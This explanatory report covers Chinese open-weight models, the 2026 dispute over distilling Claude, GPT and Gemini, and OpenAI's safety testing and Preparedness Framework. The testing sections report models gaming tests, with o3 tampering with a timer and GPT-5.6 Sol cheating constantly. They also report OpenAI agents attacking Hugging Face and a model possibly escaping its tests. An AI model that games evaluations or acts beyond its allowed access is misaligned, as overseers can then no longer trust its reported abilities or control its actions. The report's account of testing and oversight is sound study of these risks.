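Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* for SemiAnalysis, are less confident that compute protects the leaders. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). In each era, a closed laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out how it did so. With each new era, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that began it.

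The time needed to match the first model of an era can shrink while the newest closed model stays equally far ahead. R1 caught up with o1 quickly, but OpenAI had already presented o3 in December 2024. With only three eras, the trend in catch-up times depends heavily on which models and tests Cloutier and colleagues chose for each. They also say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

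### Open weights after R1

R1 affected what other Chinese companies published more than how far they were from the frontier. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in 2025 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household appliances, started its MiMo series the same year. The food-delivery company Meituan followed in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul.

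Gul sees the large number of developers as a strength, because China can stay near the frontier even if one or two companies fail. By Ho's reasoning it is also a weakness, because dozens of companies divide a scarce supply of chips and repeat one another's experiments. The companies reduce this waste by publishing their models' weights, because each can start from the others' results.

The House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) describe open weights as a state-backed Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Baidu's change of policy suggests that competition also played a large part. The companies don't all follow the same policy either, since Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best closed.

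### American customers

American companies have adopted these models in large numbers. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens requested from the United States in August 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure leaves out companies that run a model on their own servers. It also overstates the Chinese share, because most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter.

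Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Adapted versions of Qwen now handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with Airbnb's guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash uses 25 Chinese model families and estimates that replacing one of them could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The legal AI company Harvey built its first model on Kimi K3, according to Chen's *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (2026), written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which has an interest in promoting such stories.

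Price is a large part of the appeal. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when companies buy access from the developer. Companies can also retrain an open model on their own data, which closed models allow only to a limited extent.

The Chinese laboratories earn less from this success than it might seem. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Their use of Qwen may cost OpenAI and Anthropic sales, but it gives Alibaba no money for chips, so it does little to narrow the gap in compute. It does make American companies dependent on future Chinese releases, although nobody can take back weights they have already downloaded.

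The security risks are harder to judge. The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss dangerous behaviour in Chinese models. Uren considers this warning vague because it applies to any AI system. Running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk that customer data will reach China. DoorDash also treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

Political pressure may now slow this adoption. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that in October 2026 the government made public an order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, plans to look into phasing out Chinese models. The administration is also considering making companies disclose their use of such models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. The committees want a national programme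 to build American open-weight models, which Uren thinks would do more than restrictions. Also in October, Nvidia and the American start-up Reflection released open models for businesses, and DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices in response, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

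## Training on rivals' outputs: the distillation dispute of 2026

In 2026 American AI companies, and then the US government, accused Chinese laboratories of making up for their shortage of chips by training on answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini. It is hard to establish how much those answers improved the Chinese models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation cuts the American lead roughly in half, from 13 months to 6.5, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

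### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) answers many prompts, and a developer trains another model (the student) to write the same answers. As in pre-training, the student learns to predict the next token, but the training text is the teacher's answers. A developer who owns the teacher can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to the other possible tokens. Customers of a closed model usually can't do this because they see only the text.

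A student model gets much more information from a teacher's solution than from reinforcement learning. A solution of 2,000 tokens provides 2,000 small corrections, while a reinforcement learning attempt of the same length gets a single reward. If a weak model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, there is a 98% chance that all 16 attempts in a group (the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero) will fail, and the model will learn nothing from them.

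*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, explains that a teacher model can write practice problems, clean training data and grade the student's work, as well as supply answers. Grading is valuable because R1's method worked well only where a simple program could check the result. A strong model can judge harder cases, such as whether a large program still works properly after being rewritten in another language.

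Most distillation is ordinary practice. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* recalls that in October 2024 OpenAI encouraged customers to distil its models through its own service. American companies learn from Chinese models too. Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out that this was legal.

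The dispute is about distillation without permission. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models, and Toner (2026) told the US Senate that the companies regard the Chinese campaigns as a breach of contract. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, adds the safety objection that a distilled model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

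### What experiments show

DeepSeek itself provided some of the best evidence in January 2025, when it fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on the roughly 800,000 examples it had collected for R1. Epoch AI compares the fine-tuned models' scores, in percent, with R1's.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
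| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest model scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on the harder AIME problems. On GPQA it does little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

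DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Guo and colleagues report that the model scored 47% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps, compared with 72.6% after distillation from R1. For a small model, distillation clearly worked better than reinforcement learning alone. But R1 had learned its reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, so someone still had to pay for that training.

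The compute that distillation saves is harder to estimate. Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds that the distilled Qwen models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach their GPQA scores and at least a hundred times less to reach their MATH scores. He distrusts such large savings because they differ so much between the two tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a broader comparison. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which at equal size means about a sixth of the compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Ho therefore roughly estimates that distillation reduces compute several-fold when the student model has to be good at many things.

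### The accusations

OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a memo of 12 February 2026, according to TechInformed. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and more accusations followed.

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
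| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| 23 April | White House | Unnamed foreign entities, mainly in China | "Industrial-scale" campaigns |
| 10 June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts |
| 8 September | Three US agencies | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Campaigns since late 2024 |
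| September | Anthropic | Seven laboratories, including Alibaba and Xiaomi | 151 million exchanges by Alibaba |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators, which Kundu describes in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. The accusation covered activity from 22 April to 5 June. The larger figure of 151 million comes from ChinaTalk and may include the earlier 28.8 million, because Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

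The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value for training. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of this would exceed R1's 6.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be 8 to 21 times as much. The shares were also very unequal. If every exchange was about the same length, MiniMax got well over 100 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.4 to 3.6 billion, which is less than R1's fine-tuning data but perhaps enough for a useful experiment.

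In the September advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency went further than the companies had in February. They called distillation the core of how the six Chinese companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also objected that DeepSeek's figure of 5.6 million dollars leaves out the cost of data from distillation. The figure does leave that out, but DeepSeek had already said that it covered only V3's final training run.

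### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in mid-July, about five months after Anthropic's first accusation. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes it as rivaling Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded by warning that the United States could sanction Chinese models over alleged intellectual property theft, and Trump threatened to block American access to them. Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying".

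Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that K3 owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and money. She also compared distillation to teaching to the test, which can raise scores without an equal gain in understanding. K3's results fit this comparison to some extent, since scaling01 showed that it looked closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index than on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a laboratory that focused on everyday coding could show the same pattern without copying anyone.

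The dates make it unlikely that K3 learned much from Fable 5 itself. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the Commerce Department restricted it three days later. Anthropic then disabled public access worldwide, according to Kundu. Moonshot could have used answers from older Claude models, which were available for much longer.

### What the accused say and what outsiders can check

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba did not answer the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June, and none of the six companies answered The Next Web in September. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, argued in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang,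 2026) that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and keep a monopoly. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) similarly argues that American companies present a widely accepted technique as theft.

These replies defend distillation in general but don't address the fake accounts. A company facing sanctions has good reason to say nothing, so its silence isn't an admission.

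Some evidence comes from outside the American companies. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, found Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe distillation of leading models, including forms that the models' owners forbid. Many of the researchers who worked on avoiding detection had ties to the military, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CNAS also cites a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. This evidence makes the accusations more believable, but outsiders would need the companies' records to confirm the number of accounts or exchanges.

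The Chinese government's role is even less certain. Anthropic told the senators in June that Beijing was complicit. The three American agencies, which can draw on their own intelligence, wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The blog Interconnected, whose writer visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, including the three accused in February, objected that people in Washington had begun to speak as if all of China distilled. The objection was fair when Anthropic had named three companies, but it had less force by September because the list then included most of China's top laboratories.

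### Converting compute into months

The Institute for Progress starts from the 16-fold compute advantage, which includes the computing power that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. It argues that, based on history, an advantage of this size should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates from evidence such as the R1 experiments that distillation removes 6.5 months of that lead. This leaves 6.5 months, which is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI observed.

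A simple formula shows what these numbers imply. Let *R* be the leader's compute advantage and *g* the factor by which effective compute grows each year, counting both extra chips and better methods. If both sides have equally good methods, the follower's lag in months is

*L* = 12 × ln *R* / ln *g*.

With *R* = 16, a lag of 13 months means that *g* is about 13. Distillation can be treated as a factor *d* that multiplies the follower's compute, which gives

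*L* = 12 × ln(*R* / *d*) / ln *g*.

To cut the lag in half, *d* must be the square root of 16, which is 4, so the estimate assumes that distillation helps a laboratory as much as quadrupling its compute. Ho's "several-fold" is in the same range, but this isn't strong confirmation because he and the Institute for Progress both rely on the R1 experiments. In those experiments, the student model could also learn from R1's full reasoning, whereas the American companies hide the full reasoning of their models.

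The result depends heavily on the growth rate. The last column below shows how large *d* would have to be to explain a seven-month lag.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Lag from a 16-fold disadvantage | Boost needed from distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 16 months | 4.8-fold |
| 13-fold | 13 months | 3.6-fold |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 3.2-fold |
| 64-fold | 8 months | 1.4-fold |
| 240-fold | 6 months | None |

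The last two rows are based on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It estimates that the compute needed for a given score falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one combines the data. Multiplying these rates by the fourfold growth in training compute gives 64-fold and 240-fold a year. At the higher rate, the shortage of chips alone would explain the Chinese lag, which would imply that distillation had not reduced it. However, such high rates probably include the effect of distillation, because many of the models that match older ones with less compute have learned from stronger models. The rates are therefore not evidence that distillation is unimportant.

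American laboratories use much of their compute to serve customers, so their advantage in research may be smaller than 16-fold. With *R* = 10 and *g* = 13, the expected lag is 11 months, and distillation has to explain only four. The real lag may also be longer than it appears. ChinaTalk adds two months for models that American companies hold back before release. On its own, this adjustment raises the lag to nine months and also leaves four for distillation to explain.

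Half the lead is therefore a reasonable estimate but not a measurement, and it comes from an organisation that campaigns for stricter chip controls. A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outsider has.

### Other reasons the gap stays small

Distilled answers can't replace reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports Lambert's argument that a model usually needs a great deal of its own trial and error to reason well in many settings. Distillation can give the model a better start, but a laboratory still needs practice tasks, systems that check the results, and engineers who can run the training.

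A laboratory can also buy some of these things. American companies pay high prices for the newest training data and practice tasks, and ChinaTalk says the sellers often offer them more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. A follower that waits can get the same training for perhaps a tenth of the price, without sending any prompts to Claude. ChinaTalk calls all these advantages of following "drafting", after cyclists who ride in each other's slipstream, and estimates that together they are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. It therefore argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would slow down too.

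CNAS interprets the market for training data differently. It takes China's shortage of companies that supply expert data and practice tasks as a sign that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation instead. It also argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would hardly invest so much in these campaigns if they gained nothing. They probably do gain something, but the argument doesn't show how much. Collecting a rival model's answers costs far less than a large training run, so a laboratory might do it to gain only a few weeks.

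Benchmark scores can't settle the question. Chinese models do relatively well on software tasks and worse on abstract puzzles. CNAS concedes that this could mean either that coding is easier to distil or that Chinese laboratories chose to devote their limited compute to it.

### Countermeasures and who pays for them

American companies now hide their models' full reasoning, look for suspicious patterns of use, check accounts more carefully and share warning signs with each other. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence points to a 90 to 99% reduction in the data distillers collect. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies measured these effects themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards.

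A campaign like MiniMax's, with more than 100 billion tokens, would still yield over 10 billion after a 90% reduction, more than all of R1's fine-tuning data. After a 99% reduction it would yield about one billion. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its coding ability less than its mathematical ability, because customers need to see the code it writes and the actions it takes.

These measures also hinder legitimate researchers. Those who study whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer need to see that reasoning, and a summary is a poor substitute. According to Techzine, Claude Fable 5 can also be deliberately unhelpful when it detects distillation. A researcher who triggers this response by accident could mistake it for a weakness of the model. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* reports that Anthropic at first kept this measure hidden and disclosed it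 after developers protested.

In September, though, the three agencies recommended subtly altering answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. But nobody can perfectly distinguish distillers from researchers. If 100 of 100,000 accounts belonged to distillers, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 95 distillers and 999 ordinary customers.

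Lambert also worries about the term "distillation attack". In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he supports stopping Chinese laboratories that break into restricted model outputs, but he calls the term horrible and fears it will discredit a technique that universities and small companies need.

### Anthropic's paper on 2028

On 14 May 2026, between its accusations against MiniMax and Alibaba, Anthropic set out what it wanted from the government. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and curbed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it has done neither, and its lead is only a few months.

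Anthropic asks for stricter action against chip smuggling and the use of foreign data centres, more support for exports of American AI, and a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal. The last request suggests that current law is at least uncertain. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies and governments to neglect safety, and that a large lead would make it easier to reach agreements with China. It notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. However, a longer lead over China would do little to reduce the pressure that Anthropic and OpenAI put on each other.

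Tian's charge about the June letter, that Anthropic wants to protect a monopoly, also applies to this paper. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and nearly everything it asks for would weaken cheaper competitors. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint about distillation alongside the 1.5 billion dollars the company had agreed to pay to settle a copyright case over its own training data. But Anthropic gives up sales by refusing to offer Claude in China, and a commercial interest doesn't make its claims false. A more serious problem is that Anthropic can fit almost any outcome into its argument. It treats Chinese laboratories' complaints about a lack of chips as proof that the controls work, and it blames smuggling and distillation when those laboratories keep up.

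Based on the Institute for Progress's numbers, a 16-fold advantage in compute with no distillation would produce a lead of 13 months, near the bottom of the range Anthropic promised. If China also lost all its rented and smuggled chips, the advantage would rise to 29-fold and the lead to about 16 months. A 24-month lead would require an advantage of about 170-fold. Anthropic expects AI to help American laboratories improve their models, which could lengthen the lead if Chinese laboratories gain less from it. But if progress speeds up for everyone, the same advantage in compute will produce a shorter lead.

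## Safety testing under release deadlines at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. It had given testers about six months with GPT-4. In 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* named the American companies Google, Meta and xAI as competitors OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of.

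### What testing before a release involves

Capability tests check whether a model could do something dangerous, such as break into a network or help a beginner make a biological weapon. In November 2025, METR, a research non-profit that studies how well models work without supervision, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 170 software tasks. Human contractors had done most of these tasks, so METR knew roughly how long each takes a person. It estimated that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 2 hours 40 minutes, with a margin of error from 75 minutes to nearly six hours.

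In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. For the reasoning model o3, OpenAI showed its red-teamers answers from several unnamed models side by side and asked which was the least safe. According to OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, outside groups also tested the models, with Apollo Research looking for deception and Pattern Labs for hacking skills, and the American and British governments' AI institutes had early access too.

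Computers can run thousands of tests in parallel, but detecting rare behaviour takes many attempts. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts, for example by tampering with the timer measuring its program's speed. If a model cheats once in 100 attempts, a tester who runs 100 has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one who runs 300 has a 95% chance. For behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a 95% chance requires about 30,000 attempts. People then have to read the suspicious attempts and decide what happened.

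Testers also need time for elicitation, the search for instructions and tools that bring out a model's full ability. Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. METR spent about one working day per model on this when it evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, and warned that the models might perform much better with other software around them. When METR tested o1-preview in September 2024, it measured no more ability than the best public models had, but it couldn't confidently set an upper limit on what the model could do.

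Developers usually keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so a test result for an early version may not hold for the final one. If a test finds a serious problem, the developer has to change the model and test it again, and a fixed launch date leaves little time for this.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI promised the White House in July 2023 that it would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was its first big chance to apply the testing rules it had written since then. The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, cited three people who said that some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

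A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which ran the tests, agreed that they took one week and that the schedule had been "squeezed", but told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had agreed with the company's leaders, including the technology chief Mira Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the results were alarming. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some audio and video features for more safety work.

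Both sides agree that testing was given a week and that the launch date was fixed. They disagree only about whether a week was enough. The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, since the company could have kept its launch date without releasing a model that failed. But the plan helps only if the tests find the problem, and a squeezed schedule makes that less likely. The Preparedness team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results internally, that it would have little time to analyse them. The team member himself said his colleagues agreed afterwards not to do it that way again.

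### The departures and the promised compute

Jan Leike resigned two days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. He had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left at the same time. The team studied how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its members to other groups.

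When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to this share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, also wrote that it had at times struggled for compute.

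Even if kept in full, the promise was smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI's computing capacity grew more than ninefold from 2023 to 2025. If "secured" meant only the chips running in 2023, a fifth of them would have equalled about 2% of capacity in 2025. The word may also have covered chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

The Superalignment team did long-term research and had no part in approving GPT-4o, so its closure doesn't show that the tests were poor. The closure does support Leike's complaint about priorities, because OpenAI had specified a figure for this commitment and, if Fortune's sources are right, didn't meet it.

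### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report was based on eight people familiar with the work, who also described fewer resources and less thorough tests. One tester called the haste "reckless". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) notes that the company had previously allowed months for testing.

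OpenAI responded that automation had made testing faster. Four days after the newspaper's report, it said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it had built a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up, and that experts would still examine some risks in depth.

This defence is partly reasonable. GPT-4 was also the first model of its strength, and a small improvement on a tested model needs less work than a new generation. But automation speeds up running the tests much more than eliciting the model's capabilities, reading the results or deciding what to do about them. It also works best when tests for a danger already exist. And o3, which came out five days after the Financial Times' report, was a leading reasoning model and more than a small improvement.

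OpenAI also tests some models less because it considers them variants of others. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. The security company SplxAI told CyberScoop that it saw less difference between frontier models and such variants than OpenAI did, and that it had needed four to five hours to write instructions that made GPT-4.1 behave well. OpenAI (2026) treated most safety results for GPT-5.5 as valid for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same network with more computing per answer. It tested the Pro version separately only where it thought the extra computing could matter. GPT-5.5 Pro later set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

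### How long outsiders had

METR spent 15 days testing earlier versions of o3 and o4-mini. That was long enough to discover o3's cheating, but METR said that tests of a finished model allow only limited assurances. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes had already given OpenAI their first findings on o1 before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

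Reports of this kind became less frequent just as OpenAI released models faster. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes no report on an OpenAI model between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in those seven months. A late November 2026 copy of the list also has no report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September. The list covers only METR's own work, and other groups may have tested these models.

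The access outside testers get matters as much as the time they have. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a version with its guardrails removed, and the model's normally hidden reasoning. METR (2026) doesn't say how long it had, but a few more days would hardly have helped, because the model cheated so often that METR couldn't measure its ability. The model could do 11-hour tasks half the time if METR counted cheating as failure, but that figure rose above 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

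METR's conclusion that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk also rested partly on OpenAI's assurances, for example that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. METR assumed these assurances were true without verifying them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warns the public not to rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

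Outside evaluators got better access after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each had one researcher inside OpenAI, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Their full 61-page report went to OpenAI, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive passages.

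ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training. Evaluators who start during training don't have to fit all their work into the days before a launch.

### The Preparedness Framework

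OpenAI's testing rules date from October 2023, when it set up the Preparedness team. That December it published the first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) called a "living document". Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the Critical level if it could open new ones.

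Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High capability level, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical. The Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leaders decide. In the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked risk and left it to other company policies.

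In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had announced a month earlier that it would ask government agencies and independent groups to test Astra before deployment.

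The framework is less clear about what a rating requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that only the cybersecurity rating triggers safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer. That rating led to a dispute in February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex became the first model to reach High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts said OpenAI had not put the required misalignment safeguards in place, and OpenAI answered that its framework did not require them in this case. Because OpenAI writes and interprets the rules, no outsider could settle the question.

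### The clause on rivals

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause lets OpenAI compete on easier terms in such cases, whereas its 2018 Charter had promised to stop competing with a careful rival.

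The argument for the clause is that a safeguard protects little once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere. Suppose a rival's unprotected model enables 20 criminals to break into company networks. If OpenAI's model is no better at this, strict safeguards stop almost nobody and mainly inconvenience honest customers. If OpenAI's model would enable 50, dropping the safeguards lets 30 more criminals break in. So the argument works only when the rival's model is about as capable. OpenAI should catch the difference when it assesses overall risk, but no outsider is required to check its assessment.

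OpenAI's threat to cut corners if a rival does might also deter the rival from doing so. With the original payoffs from the example based on Askell and colleagues' analysis, the rival gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 over three releases if both companies are careful. If the rival cuts corners and OpenAI does the same from the next release on, the rival gets only 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The threat does not deter a rival that thinks the dangers are imaginary, because it expects to lose nothing when OpenAI becomes less careful too.

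The main objection is that if every developer adopted the clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. The clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, but sets no independent minimum. OpenAI would also be losing customers when it had to judge whether the risks had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, was among the clause's critics. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after the reports of shortened tests.

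OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. Secret use is unlikely because the company would have had to announce the change publicly. This requirement is the most useful of the conditions because outsiders can hold the company to it. The clause could still influence how OpenAI interprets its thresholds.

### How the rules changed in 2026

Later changes mostly made the rules stricter. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework to add more monitoring and put safeguards in place earlier in development, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements.

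OpenAI fitted its safety tests for GPT-4o to the release date, but in autumn 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A finished new version had apparently not come out by mid-November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's current review process. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI concedes that this slows its releases.

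It is less clear who oversees this work. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it and said that leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, observes that both sides describe the work as split by subject among senior staff. So the dispute is about what to call the change. The practical danger is that a risk spanning two subjects, such as a model that uses hacking skills to escape its own tests, might be missed because neither subject's leader takes responsibility for it.

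Part of OpenAI's practice now also has a legal basis. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act, while the Preparedness Framework still applies to risks the law doesn't cover. OpenAI can loosen its own rules, but not the Act, when a rival is careless.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the safety ratings

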